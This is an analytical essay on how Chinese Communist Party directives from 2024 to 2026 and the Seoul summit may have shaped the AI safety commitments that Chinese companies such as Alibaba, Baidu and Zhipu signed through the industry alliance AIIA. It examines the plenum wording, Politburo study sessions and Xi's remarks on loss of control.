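# Party-state directives on AI safety and the commitments of Chinese AI companies

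## The Party bodies, the industry alliance and the question of cause

In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence. Five months later seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a list of AI safety commitments. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president, has since spoken of AI risk in stronger terms, in April 2025 and again in July 2026. The Chinese commitments also resemble promises that sixteen companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the Party's call, and parts of the two texts match almost word for word. The Chinese companies may have been following instructions passed down from the leadership through the ministries, the example set in Seoul, or both. Judging how much each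 mattered requires some knowledge of who does what in the Chinese system.

### How the leadership makes its wishes known

In China the Party stands above the government and its ministries, hence the common term "party-state". Every five years the Party holds a National Congress, which forms a Central Committee. The present one has 205 full and 171 alternate members, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's third plenums have reshaped its economy*. Power is concentrated further in the Politburo, made up of the top 24 officials, and then in its seven-member Standing Committee, led by Xi. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee. The third plenum of each term usually deals with economic and social policy. At its close, the Central Committee adopts a long document called a decision (officially translated as "resolution" in 2024), which sets out reform plans for about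 five years.

According to Xi's *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, the Politburo set up a group in November 2023, headed by Xi, to draft the 2024 decision. In May 2024 the leadership sent a draft to selected Party members and also sought the views of companies, scholars and experts. The group received 1,911 opinions and made 221 revisions. Those numbers cover the whole document, so they don't show when the line on AI was added or who wanted it. They do show that a plenum decision is both an order from above and partly a digest of what ministries, firms and advisers have asked for. A line in it may have begun in the same offices that later carry it out.

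Most of the decision is written in general terms. Trivium China (2024), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, warned its clients that the effect of the reforms would depend on how the system interpreted and implemented them. Two Party publishing houses promptly issued a question-and-answer book to help readers understand and apply the 2024 text. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has translated parts of the book.

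At a study session, which is smaller, an expert briefs the Politburo on a chosen subject and Xi sets out his own view. The practice dates from December 2002, according to the China Policy Institute's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*. The present Politburo held its 27th session in July 2026, on national defence. AI has been the subject twice, in 2018 and in April 2025. The sessions presumably teach the leaders something, but the choice of topic also signals priorities to officials across the country, according to the Center for Strategic Translation, which publishes a glossary of Party terms. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2025 session, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says the signal is also for industry.

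The public gets a readout, an official summary published by the state news agency Xinhua. Specialists compare it with earlier ones for new or missing phrases, because the wording is careful and there is usually little else to go on. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in the same forum that the 2025 readout mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence. She took this to mean that the leaders did not want to put such subjects at the centre, at least before outsiders, and "perhaps in their own thinking as well". The method is limited because a readout does not show whether an omission reflects the leaders' own thinking or only what they want outsiders to see.

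Plenum decisions and study-session speeches are political signals, public statements in which the top leadership tells officials and companies what it wants, usually without specifying who must do what. They do not bind companies the way regulations do. Officials read them because their own plans will have to follow the leadership's position, and companies read them because those plans tend to become rules. After the plenum, Trivium China advised firms to identify the reforms that affected their interests and try to influence, or at least monitor, how the authorities carried them out.

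### The ministry's side and the regulator's side

The December 2024 commitments came out of the part of the state that promotes industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and is in Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing's portfolio. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose experts often publish the ministry's views and help write policy. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of state-linked bodies that do the work of foreign AI safety institutes, reports that CAICT has tested AI systems since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations. These included Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, which all later signed the commitments. Companies take part in the evaluations largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

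CAICT in turn runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which had more than 500 members by 2021. CAICT supplies the secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, was also the alliance's secretary-general when the two bodies promoted a revised version of the commitments in July 2025. The industry self-regulation that AIIA promotes is therefore linked to a ministry through CAICT. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge that became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Companies that know this history have reason to take a voluntary text seriously.

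Those rules, however, came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and of AI-generated content. It answers to a Party commission on cyberspace, and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Unlike CAICT and AIIA, CAC can keep a product off the market. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them, and regulators test the model before registration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counts 302 registrations by the end of 2024.

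TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is formally part of the national standards administration but works closely with CAC. In September 2024 it published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks and how to manage them, and revised it a year later under CAC's guidance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

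None of these bodies has sole authority over advanced AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned talks between Washington and Beijing about AI safety, calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design", with several agencies holding overlapping mandates and checking one another. In such a system, any agency can act on a signal that names none of them. MIIT's side could have backed a set of commitments because the leadership wanted safety, or because a rival regulator might otherwise have taken control of the area.

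### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security, depending on context. At the 2018 study session the leaders asked for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Xi repeated the phrase in 2025. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, used "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while contributors to its 2025 forum used "safe" instead of "secure". "Secure" suggests that the state wants AI under its own control and out of foreign hands, while "safe" suggests that it wants machines that do not go wrong. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also for Carnegie, judged from the context that for years senior leaders had mostly meant national security and sovereign control.

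In 2024 CAICT and AIIA built an *anquan* benchmark of 400,000 questions, known in English as the AI Safety Benchmark. It tests whether a model leaks personal data, produces politically sensitive content or shows "anti-human inclinations". A foreign reader would class these as matters of privacy, censorship and loss of control (the risk that an AI system acts beyond people's ability to direct or stop it), respectively. A company that promises *anquan* testing may mean any or all of these.

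### Three explanations

Both sets of commitments are voluntary. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. In December 2024, AIIA published the AI Safety Commitments, in which seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, made six pledges on safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research.

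One explanation for the Chinese text is that the ministry and the bodies tied to it were responding to a Party directive. The Central Committee called for AI safety oversight in July, and by December AIIA had a pledge for companies to sign. The ties between MIIT, CAICT and AIIA make this explanation plausible, as does the authority of a plenum decision. Concordia AI wrote in early 2025 that the Party's call would "certainly be implemented" and that only the steps were unclear. But oversight means that someone monitors the companies, whereas the pledge committed them only to monitoring themselves, with no timetable. A ministry might offer such a pledge as a first step towards oversight, or might equally use it to delay oversight.

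Another explanation is that AIIA adapted a foreign model. Singer makes the best case for this, citing similar promises and sometimes identical language as good reasons to think that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The people behind the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer also sees a pattern in which China prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic one in the Party's own vocabulary. Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a British summit. But the borrowing was selective. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model that crossed them, but AIIA adopted no such promise. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too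 restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy. If so, domestic politics influenced what AIIA borrowed, even if it did not prompt the borrowing.

A third possibility is that the initiative came from people in between. In Sheehan's account, Chinese scientists and policy scholars have more say in technology policy than their American peers because they fill the government's advisory bodies while company bosses keep quieter. Several of them signed joint statements with foreign colleagues about extreme risks from AI in 2023 and 2024. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed one in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the company signed in Seoul. In the same month, CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts, jointly invited submissions of good practice in managing the risks of the most advanced models.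 On this view, such people took their ideas from abroad, and the leadership's words mainly gave them permission to act, so that a CAICT official who wanted companies to promise more could now cite the Central Committee.

I find this the most natural picture of how such a document gets written.

The third explanation is also the hardest to refute, because any evidence for the other two is consistent with it. Without names, dates and drafts to support it, it is only a compromise between them. Concordia AI took part in these events and is also a main source on them, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other sources.

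### What could tell them apart

The Seoul summit and the plenum both came before December 2024, so the order of events does little to settle the question of cause. Evidence of earlier preparation is more useful. The joint call of March 2024 shows that CAICT was already interested in the subject before either event. If AIIA began work on its text before July, the plenum cannot have prompted that work, though it may have sped it up or raised its status. Similarly, a clause that first appears after a speech by Xi may have been influenced by the speech, unless an earlier draft or foreign text already contained it.

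Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the words are rare. AIIA's preamble uses the phrase "high-quality development", and Xi's explanation of the plenum decision uses it repeatedly, but the phrase is so common in official Chinese prose that it proves only that the drafters knew the idiom. A shared promise of red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model before release, is more specific. Even then, the wording shows which text the drafters drew on, not why they wrote their own. A ministry under political pressure could copy a foreign text simply because it was available. Open acknowledgement would help establish the motive. TC260 gave one for its September 2024 framework, which was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). AIIA credited neither the plenum nor Seoul in its commitments.

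Records of who drafted the text and who asked the companies to sign would be stronger evidence than any comparison of phrases, but they are also the scarcest. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) states that CAICT led the work on the revised version of July 2025. That statement does not identify who, if anyone, gave CAICT instructions.

Finally, one influence may change while the others do not, which would help test the explanations. If foreign governments lose interest in safety commitments and Chinese companies keep extending theirs, imitation of the Seoul commitments becomes a weaker explanation. The directive explanation becomes weaker if Xi's language grows stronger but the companies do no more than before. Neither test would be conclusive, because the industry alliance has a permanent secretariat and a large conference in Shanghai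 every July, which give it other reasons to keep issuing documents.

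## What the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 asked for

### What leaders had already said

When the Central Committee met in July 2024, Chinese leaders had been asking for *anquan*, reliable and controllable AI since the 2018 study session. A fuller version of Xi's wording appears in the question-and-answer book on the plenum decision, available in English as Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. There, Xi tells officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks and to protect the people's interests and national security. The mention of national security fits Sheehan's reading of "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" as a demand for state control.

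Gao Wen, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in 2018, warned of much graver dangers in a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board). He and several co-authors wrote that a system able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people had countermeasures ready. The paper is weak evidence of what the Politburo heard three years earlier. In July 2024, Gao was still calling such AI a distant possibility.

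Experts, however, used the language of human control before the leadership took it up. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms, which included always keeping AI under human control. Xi put almost the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, according to People's Daily (2024). Premier Li Qiang then told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control was a red line, as Concordia AI reports.

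Xi addressed the initiative to other governments. It sets out principles for international rules and gives Chinese companies no tasks, but Chinese institutions also cite it at home. CAICT, the think tank that runs AIIA, published *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk, in the same month as the company commitments. The report's opening paragraph quotes the initiative on preventing risks and making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. CAICT could therefore cite a text by Xi that was nine months older than the plenum decision. Anyone who credits the plenum with the commitments has to explain why the initiative would not have given enough authority for them.

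### Twelve characters and their translations

The plenum clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), translates it as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The clause is the second half of a sentence that begins with a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system.

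"Oversight" is a mild translation of the Chinese word *jianguan* (监管), which covers both watching an industry and regulating it. The translators, from the CPC Central Committee's institute for Party history and literature, translated it as "regulatory" in the paragraph on finance and as "oversight" in the one on social credit. An English reader could take the AI clause to mean only monitoring, but the Chinese leaves room for binding rules.

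The same translators chose "safety" for *anquan*, where Concordia AI noticed that translations of some earlier documents had "security". Leaders had used the same Chinese word since 2018, so the change in the English does not show a move towards the foreign idea of AI safety. The translation of the question-and-answer book uses "AI safety" in the heading of the relevant question and "AI security" in the answer below it.

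The choice of verbs is more informative, because it suggests that the drafters did not regard existing rules as the safety system they wanted. They asked officials to establish (建立) a system for AI safety, but elsewhere in the decision they asked only for improvements (完善) to the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Those mechanisms already included rules for public chatbots and image generators, which CAC had issued in 2023. *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision*, an analysis by NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, lends this reading some support. Xi had reportedly told the drafters to leave out reforms that were already under way, though they did not always comply.

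### What the placing shows

AI was a small part of the decision, which has sixty numbered items and about 300 reform measures. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found four mentions of AI. The decision lists AI among the strategic industries the state should promote and among subjects for cooperation with other countries. Generative AI appears in item 40, on governing cyberspace, next to the management of online public opinion.

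The AI safety clause is in item 51, on public security, in the decision's part on national security. The item covers emergency response and disaster relief first, then workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosafety, and finally cybersecurity and AI.

Sheehan infers from this order that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or public health emergencies. Because generative AI has its own line elsewhere, he also says "with confidence" that the safety clause does not refer to the Party's worries about what chatbots say. Concordia AI also reads the clause as grouping AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

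Item 51 lists AI alongside food and drug safety and cybersecurity, which supports a weaker claim than Sheehan's. Food and drug regulators prepare for mass poisonings, but they mostly deal with ordinary defects in ordinary products. AI regulators who followed that pattern might test every chatbot for privacy leaks and bad medical advice but never check whether a model could escape human control. Cybersecurity is listed closest to AI, in the same sentence, and is largely the responsibility of CAC, which also regulates content.

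Sheehan's point about content is better founded, because the difference in verbs also supports it. But it holds in practice only if officials treat the two lines as separate, and not every reader did. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, presented the planned safety system as a way to manage generative AI. It also discussed TC260's September 2024 framework as a first sign of what the system might contain, although TC260 itself attributed the framework to Xi's 2023 initiative.

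Zhuang Rongwen, director of CAC, which regulates online content, had an obvious interest in reading the decision broadly. On 12 August 2024, less than a month after the decision came out, he told Xinhua what the plenum meant for cyberspace governance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he spoke of strengthening China's own large models and computing power, guiding the use of AI in various sectors, and developing standards to hold a safety or security "bottom line".

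The placement does show that the leadership saw AI as a possible hazard to the public as well as an industry and a medium, which was a real change in the subject's status. Sheehan's first reaction, quoted in Bit Wise, was that the line was the clearest indication yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leaders. One has to turn to the official commentaries to find out which hazards they meant.

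### The official commentaries

Question 97 of the study guide is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. The answer begins with how fast the technology is developing. It warns that AI may change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, infringe on privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, which could affect economic security and social stability. It doesn't mention loss of control, biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. The closest it comes is a remark that a disruptive technology may carry risks that are hard to foresee, so officials should look for the loopholes and blind spots in each innovation.

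Sheehan describes an "official explainer" that covers jobs, privacy and international norms and likewise omits the extreme risks common in Western discussion. It is probably the same text or a closely related one. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk on Concordia AI's research, also describes official study materials whose contents match Question 97. Counting these as three separate official statements would exaggerate how much the Party had said.

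It is also somewhat unclear how much authority the text carries. Ng said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the study materials. Interpret: China credits the question-and-answer book to teams at the two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and one under its Organization Department. The book is a sanctioned interpretation either way, but if the publishers' teams wrote it, the choice of jobs and privacy as examples may reveal little about what Xi himself feared.

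The text is much firmer on the timing of regulation. It says China should learn from the "profound lessons" of countries that developed first and governed later, stop pursuing growth at the expense of safety, and develop and govern at the same time. An official could cite these lines against a colleague who wanted to wait, but they don't specify what companies should do.

The last part of the answer makes it harder to separate the Party directive from foreign models as explanations. The compilers list American AI safety standards, the European Union's AI regulation and Britain's 2023 summit among the reasons for a Chinese system. They want China to take part in global AI governance and to lead it, and they cite Xi's 2023 initiative as its contribution so far. The Party's explanation of the directive thus rested partly on what foreign governments were doing, and an official who took it seriously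 would have had good reason to study foreign texts. However, the compilers' examples are all acts of governments, and they do not mention the Seoul summit or any promise made by companies.

An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the foreign idea of AI safety. Sheehan reports that it stressed the potential safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and technology to keep general-purpose models safe and controllable. It addressed the behaviour of the most advanced systems, which the study guide barely discusses. But an opinion article is weaker evidence of the leadership's intentions than a plenum text, and this one called for research but not for limits on what companies may build.

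Sheehan judged in August 2024 that the documents gave a "mixed picture", which seems right. The study guide covers social and economic harm, the article covers the technical safety of large models, and neither settles the meaning of the clause. Someone drafting a policy on either data protection or loss of control could have found official support.

### What the drafters left open

The clause does not assign the work to an agency, and MIIT, CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology could all claim it. It does not specify an instrument, such as a law, a licence, a technical standard or a new institute. It sets no threshold of computing power, capability or number of users above which a model would need special scrutiny, and it requires nothing of companies.

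Much of the decision is equally general, but some parts are more specific. It promises a private sector promotion law by name and says a tax will replace the water use fee nationwide. The sentence before the AI clause lists the functions wanted for biosafety, which are monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control, while the AI clause mentions only "oversight". In April 2025, Xi asked for mechanisms for AI similar to those for biosafety, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes the plenum's wording as vague by comparison.

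Under Item 60, on implementation, departments and regions were supposed to fill such gaps by setting tasks, timelines and priorities together, designating a competent department for each reform and defining its responsibilities. Item 57 makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the decision in their own areas and encourages them to experiment. A body such as AIIA could argue without a specific mandate that a pledge by companies helped to implement the decision, so a document's fit with the clause is poor evidence that someone ordered it.

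The decision's only deadline is for officials to complete all its reforms by 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic. It does not require anyone to produce anything on AI by December 2024.

### The legislature's response

The Party group of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, met to study the decision the day after the plenum closed. According to NPC Observer, the decision names seven laws for the legislature to pass or revise, none of which concerns AI. They deal with the private sector, finance, ethnic solidarity, the environment, the supervision of officials, transnational corruption and the legislature's own powers of oversight.

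Shen Chunyao, who directs the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said after the plenum that many reforms beyond that list would also require new or amended laws. These could have included an AI law. The government had announced plans for a national one in June 2023, and in May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, still listed a draft as under preparation. But the plans moved slowly, and Concordia AI reports that in July 2024 an official of the legislature signalled that lawmaking on AI would be gradual. Ng interpreted such remarks as a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally before passing a national law.

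In January 2025 the Party's annual conference on legal affairs again mentioned the need for legislation to fill gaps in fields including AI. A more definite step came in October 2025, when Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said that China would amend the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, to strengthen the monitoring and regulation of AI security risks (China Daily, *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight*, 2025). The plan resembles the plenum decision, which mentions cybersecurity and AI safety in the same sentence, and that sentence may well have helped to put AI into this particular law. It does not explain why the legislature was interested in AI at all, since the plans for an AI law were a year older than the plenum.

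### What a company could have learned

Companies such as Alibaba and Zhipu could learn from the July 2024 decision that the leadership expected some form of official supervision of AI safety by 2029. The verb suggested something beyond the existing registration of chatbots. The provision's placement suggested that regulators might come to treat AI somewhat like food, medicines and dangerous workplaces. The text named no agency, so companies also had reason to watch which ministry moved first.

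The decision also described AI as a strategic industry the state meant to promote. Sheehan notes that policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A company had no reason to conclude from the decision that it should slow down or hold back a model.

A company had a reason to appear responsible before the rules arrived. If it can show officials its own safety procedures, it may hope that they will copy them when they start to write requirements. This incentive could make a company receptive to a pledge if someone offered one.

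But the decision could not have supplied the content of the pledge. No one could derive six promises on matters such as safety teams and model testing from twelve characters about a regulatory system, and the study guide, which covers concerns about jobs and international norms, would have helped little. The drafters must have taken the details from elsewhere, whether from Chinese standards, their own earlier work or the text from Seoul.

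## What China's leaders have said about AI risk since 2025

Statements that Chinese leaders made from 2025 onward came too late to prompt the pledge that companies signed in December 2024, but they could have influenced the revised version of July 2025 and how hard companies worked to keep their promises. The statements also show whom the leadership expected to act once it began to talk about AI risk more often.

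### Ding Xuexiang and the brakes

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the Chinese Consulate in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe accelerating unless they are sure of the brakes. Ding said that China was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve people's lives, and would not take part in "excessive international competition".

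Ding warned of rivalry between states. If countries fell into disorderly competition, he said, the result would be a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people neglect. He wanted the United Nations to lead in making rules, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity. The consulate's account puts the competition in the future. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that worries about AI escaping human control, quotes a stronger version from the C-SPAN broadcast. In it, Ding described what would follow if countries allowed "this reckless competition" to continue, which implies that the race had already begun.

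Vice Premier Ding said at Davos that China had robust regulatory systems in place and was confident of managing AI well. He asked nothing of Chinese companies. His claim is hard to reconcile with the plenum decision, which had directed officials only six months earlier to establish a system for AI safety. The audience may explain the discrepancy, since he had little reason at Davos to dwell on what China had yet to build.

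### The study session of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. Concordia AI reports that he wrote that new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global distribution of power, and accused advanced nations of maliciously blocking others from catching up. Concordia AI thinks his call for technology that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable suggests concern about loss of control. That inference seems weak, since a minister responsible for counter-intelligence could easily mean something else by "controllable".

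Ten days later the Politburo held its first study session on AI in seven years. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had not used that phrase about AI before. Xi asked for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

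The readout does not define those systems. Monitoring presumably means tracking what AI can do and how it behaves. Early warning would alert officials to signs of danger before harm occurs, and emergency response would require people with the plans and powers to act once it has. Like the plenum's drafters, Xi did not name an agency or specify a level of danger at which anyone would have to intervene.

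In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out that such documents usually give safety a sentence or two, whereas this one gave it a separate paragraph. They also found that ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan the government revised in February 2025 contained mechanisms similar to the ones Xi asked for, though it was new for Xi himself to ask for them.

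Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises the speech in six paragraphs, only one of which deals with risk. Three others cover basic research and chips, the use of AI in industry, and government support through measures such as tax policy, procurement and training. The headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly development". Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, which Paul Triolo took as a direct response to American technology controls. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, inferred from the stress on applications that Beijing thought it could win its competition with the United States by using AI widely, without racing to build artificial general intelligence.

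The readout also mentions companies, but only in the passage on industry. Xi wanted them to lead an innovation system, with universities, research institutes and users taking part. Officials could read the safety paragraph, which comes two paragraphs later, as an instruction to write rules and build warning systems, but it does not mention companies.

The choice of speaker has probably attracted more attention than it deserves. Xinhua reported only that Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture and made suggestions, so his field of research is a poor guide to what the Politburo heard. Zheng works on computer vision and pattern recognition and has rarely discussed large models in public. Concordia AI saw his selection as a sign that the Politburo's interest extended beyond the most advanced general-purpose models. Helen Toner called him an "old-school machine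 learning researcher" and thought his selection showed that the leaders had no special interest in recent developments. But four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up accelerator with a strong focus on large models.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer considered the remark about unprecedented risks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and he read the measures Xi listed as concrete directives that "signal imminent regulatory action". Toner was more impressed by how consistent the message was with earlier ones, given how much the technology had changed since 2018. Wagner and Zhou wrote that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on AI safety. The standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and Wagner and Zhou were unsure whether a speech would make anyone work faster. They thought it plausible,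 though unconfirmed, that the gravest risks had been on the agenda.

Singer used the strength of Xi's words to predict what regulators would do, while Toner inferred the leaders' priorities from what was left unsaid. Wagner and Zhou looked at what officials were already doing. That is usually a safer basis for a forecast in a large bureaucracy, although it would miss a change of mind among the leaders.

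### Premier Li, the platforms and the Five-Year Plan

Premier Li Qiang was more specific about risks at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. China Daily reports that he mentioned machine hallucination (AI systems making things up), deepfakes and AI proliferation. The first two are familiar problems with AI products already on sale. Li asked for a consensus on how to balance development and security, much as Ding had in Davos.

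Li addressed the request mainly to other governments. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reports that he spoke days after President Donald Trump unveiled plans to slash regulation in the United States. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he announced a new Chinese-led body for international cooperation. On the same day, the conference issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). Its opening paragraph repeats the language about unprecedented opportunities and risks from a closed Politburo meeting in April, which had entered China's diplomacy within three months.

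The leadership can address companies directly when it wants to. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet, where Shi Jianzhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, spoke. Xi told officials to strengthen their guidance of online platforms, the agencies that manage online performers, and people who run popular accounts. All of them were to take up their social responsibility and spread "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content. This instruction clearly covered companies like Tencent, which signed the December 2024 commitments and runs WeChat, one of the country's biggest platforms.

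AI was a minor topic at that session. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If that is right, some of the leadership's interest in "controllable" AI comes from wanting to use AI as an instrument of control and has little to do with the technology's dangers.

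At the end of January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots that use AI. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) calculates that the current Politburo has spent about a quarter of its study sessions on technology, compared with about 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The speaker was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who had promoted the revised company commitments six months earlier. However, he spoke about how to develop new industries, and there is no record that he mentioned the commitments.

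In the official summary of his speech, translated by CSIS as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi says little about risk, asking officials only to "guard against related risks" while keeping regulation flexible and effective. The full speech came out on 1 June, according to *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026), an article in the *People's Daily*. In the Chinese text in *Qiushi*, Xi repeats the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and lists new kinds of risk that officials should prepare for, including ethical failures, the misuse of data and loss of control of technology (技术失控).

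So the readout had left out the most interesting words in the speech, unless an editor added them before June. This weakens any argument about April 2025 that relies on something going unmentioned, including Toner's. In January Xi also warned against policies coming from too many departments at once, which was a fair description of how China governed AI, and asked for central leadership and better coordination between ministries. Even so, he devoted most of the speech to growth. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), an English version of the first four of the speech's five points, he tells officials to take "extraordinary measures" against technological bottlenecks, find more money for new industries and tolerate failure.

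The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets out policy until 2030, continued in the same direction. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and finds repeated calls to "accelerate" its development and use. The planners were more guarded about general-purpose AI, the technology that worries safety researchers most. They encouraged researchers to explore paths towards it. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, read this as approval for a long-term goal on which the state would not stake everything.

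The planners also endorsed "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that regulators under this approach let a technology develop and intervene quickly once a concrete risk appears. She says China has taken a similar attitude to generative AI. The Party's 2024 study guide had drawn the opposite lesson from countries that developed first and governed later. The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator who waits for trouble needs the monitoring and early warning that Xi requested. Trigger-based regulation suits faults that officials can correct after the first few cases. It offers much less protection against irreversible accidents, which might include loss of control.

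### "Loss of control" in July 2026

Xi's tone changed in the summer. On 8 July 2026 he spoke in Beijing to a national meeting of scientists and engineers. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) gives the main theme in its title, and the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026) lists AI first among the fields in which China had produced major original results. But Xi also called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong, though the words "increasingly apparent" are thin evidence for that reading.

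Nine days later Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), made four points, the second of which was about risk. There he repeated the April 2025 list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and the older demand that AI remain under human control. Near the end he added that because the technology was advancing so fast, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

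The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*), an ordinary word also used for skidding cars and epidemics. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, since his January remark covered future technologies in general. Chinese officials had raised the idea before. MIRI quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations telling the Security Council in 2023 that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

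MIRI reads Xi's line as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is a natural reading, but Arcesati is more cautious. In Chinese policy, "control" has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's theoretical journal the day before the speech pointed to another meaning, that people keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. She thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intended.

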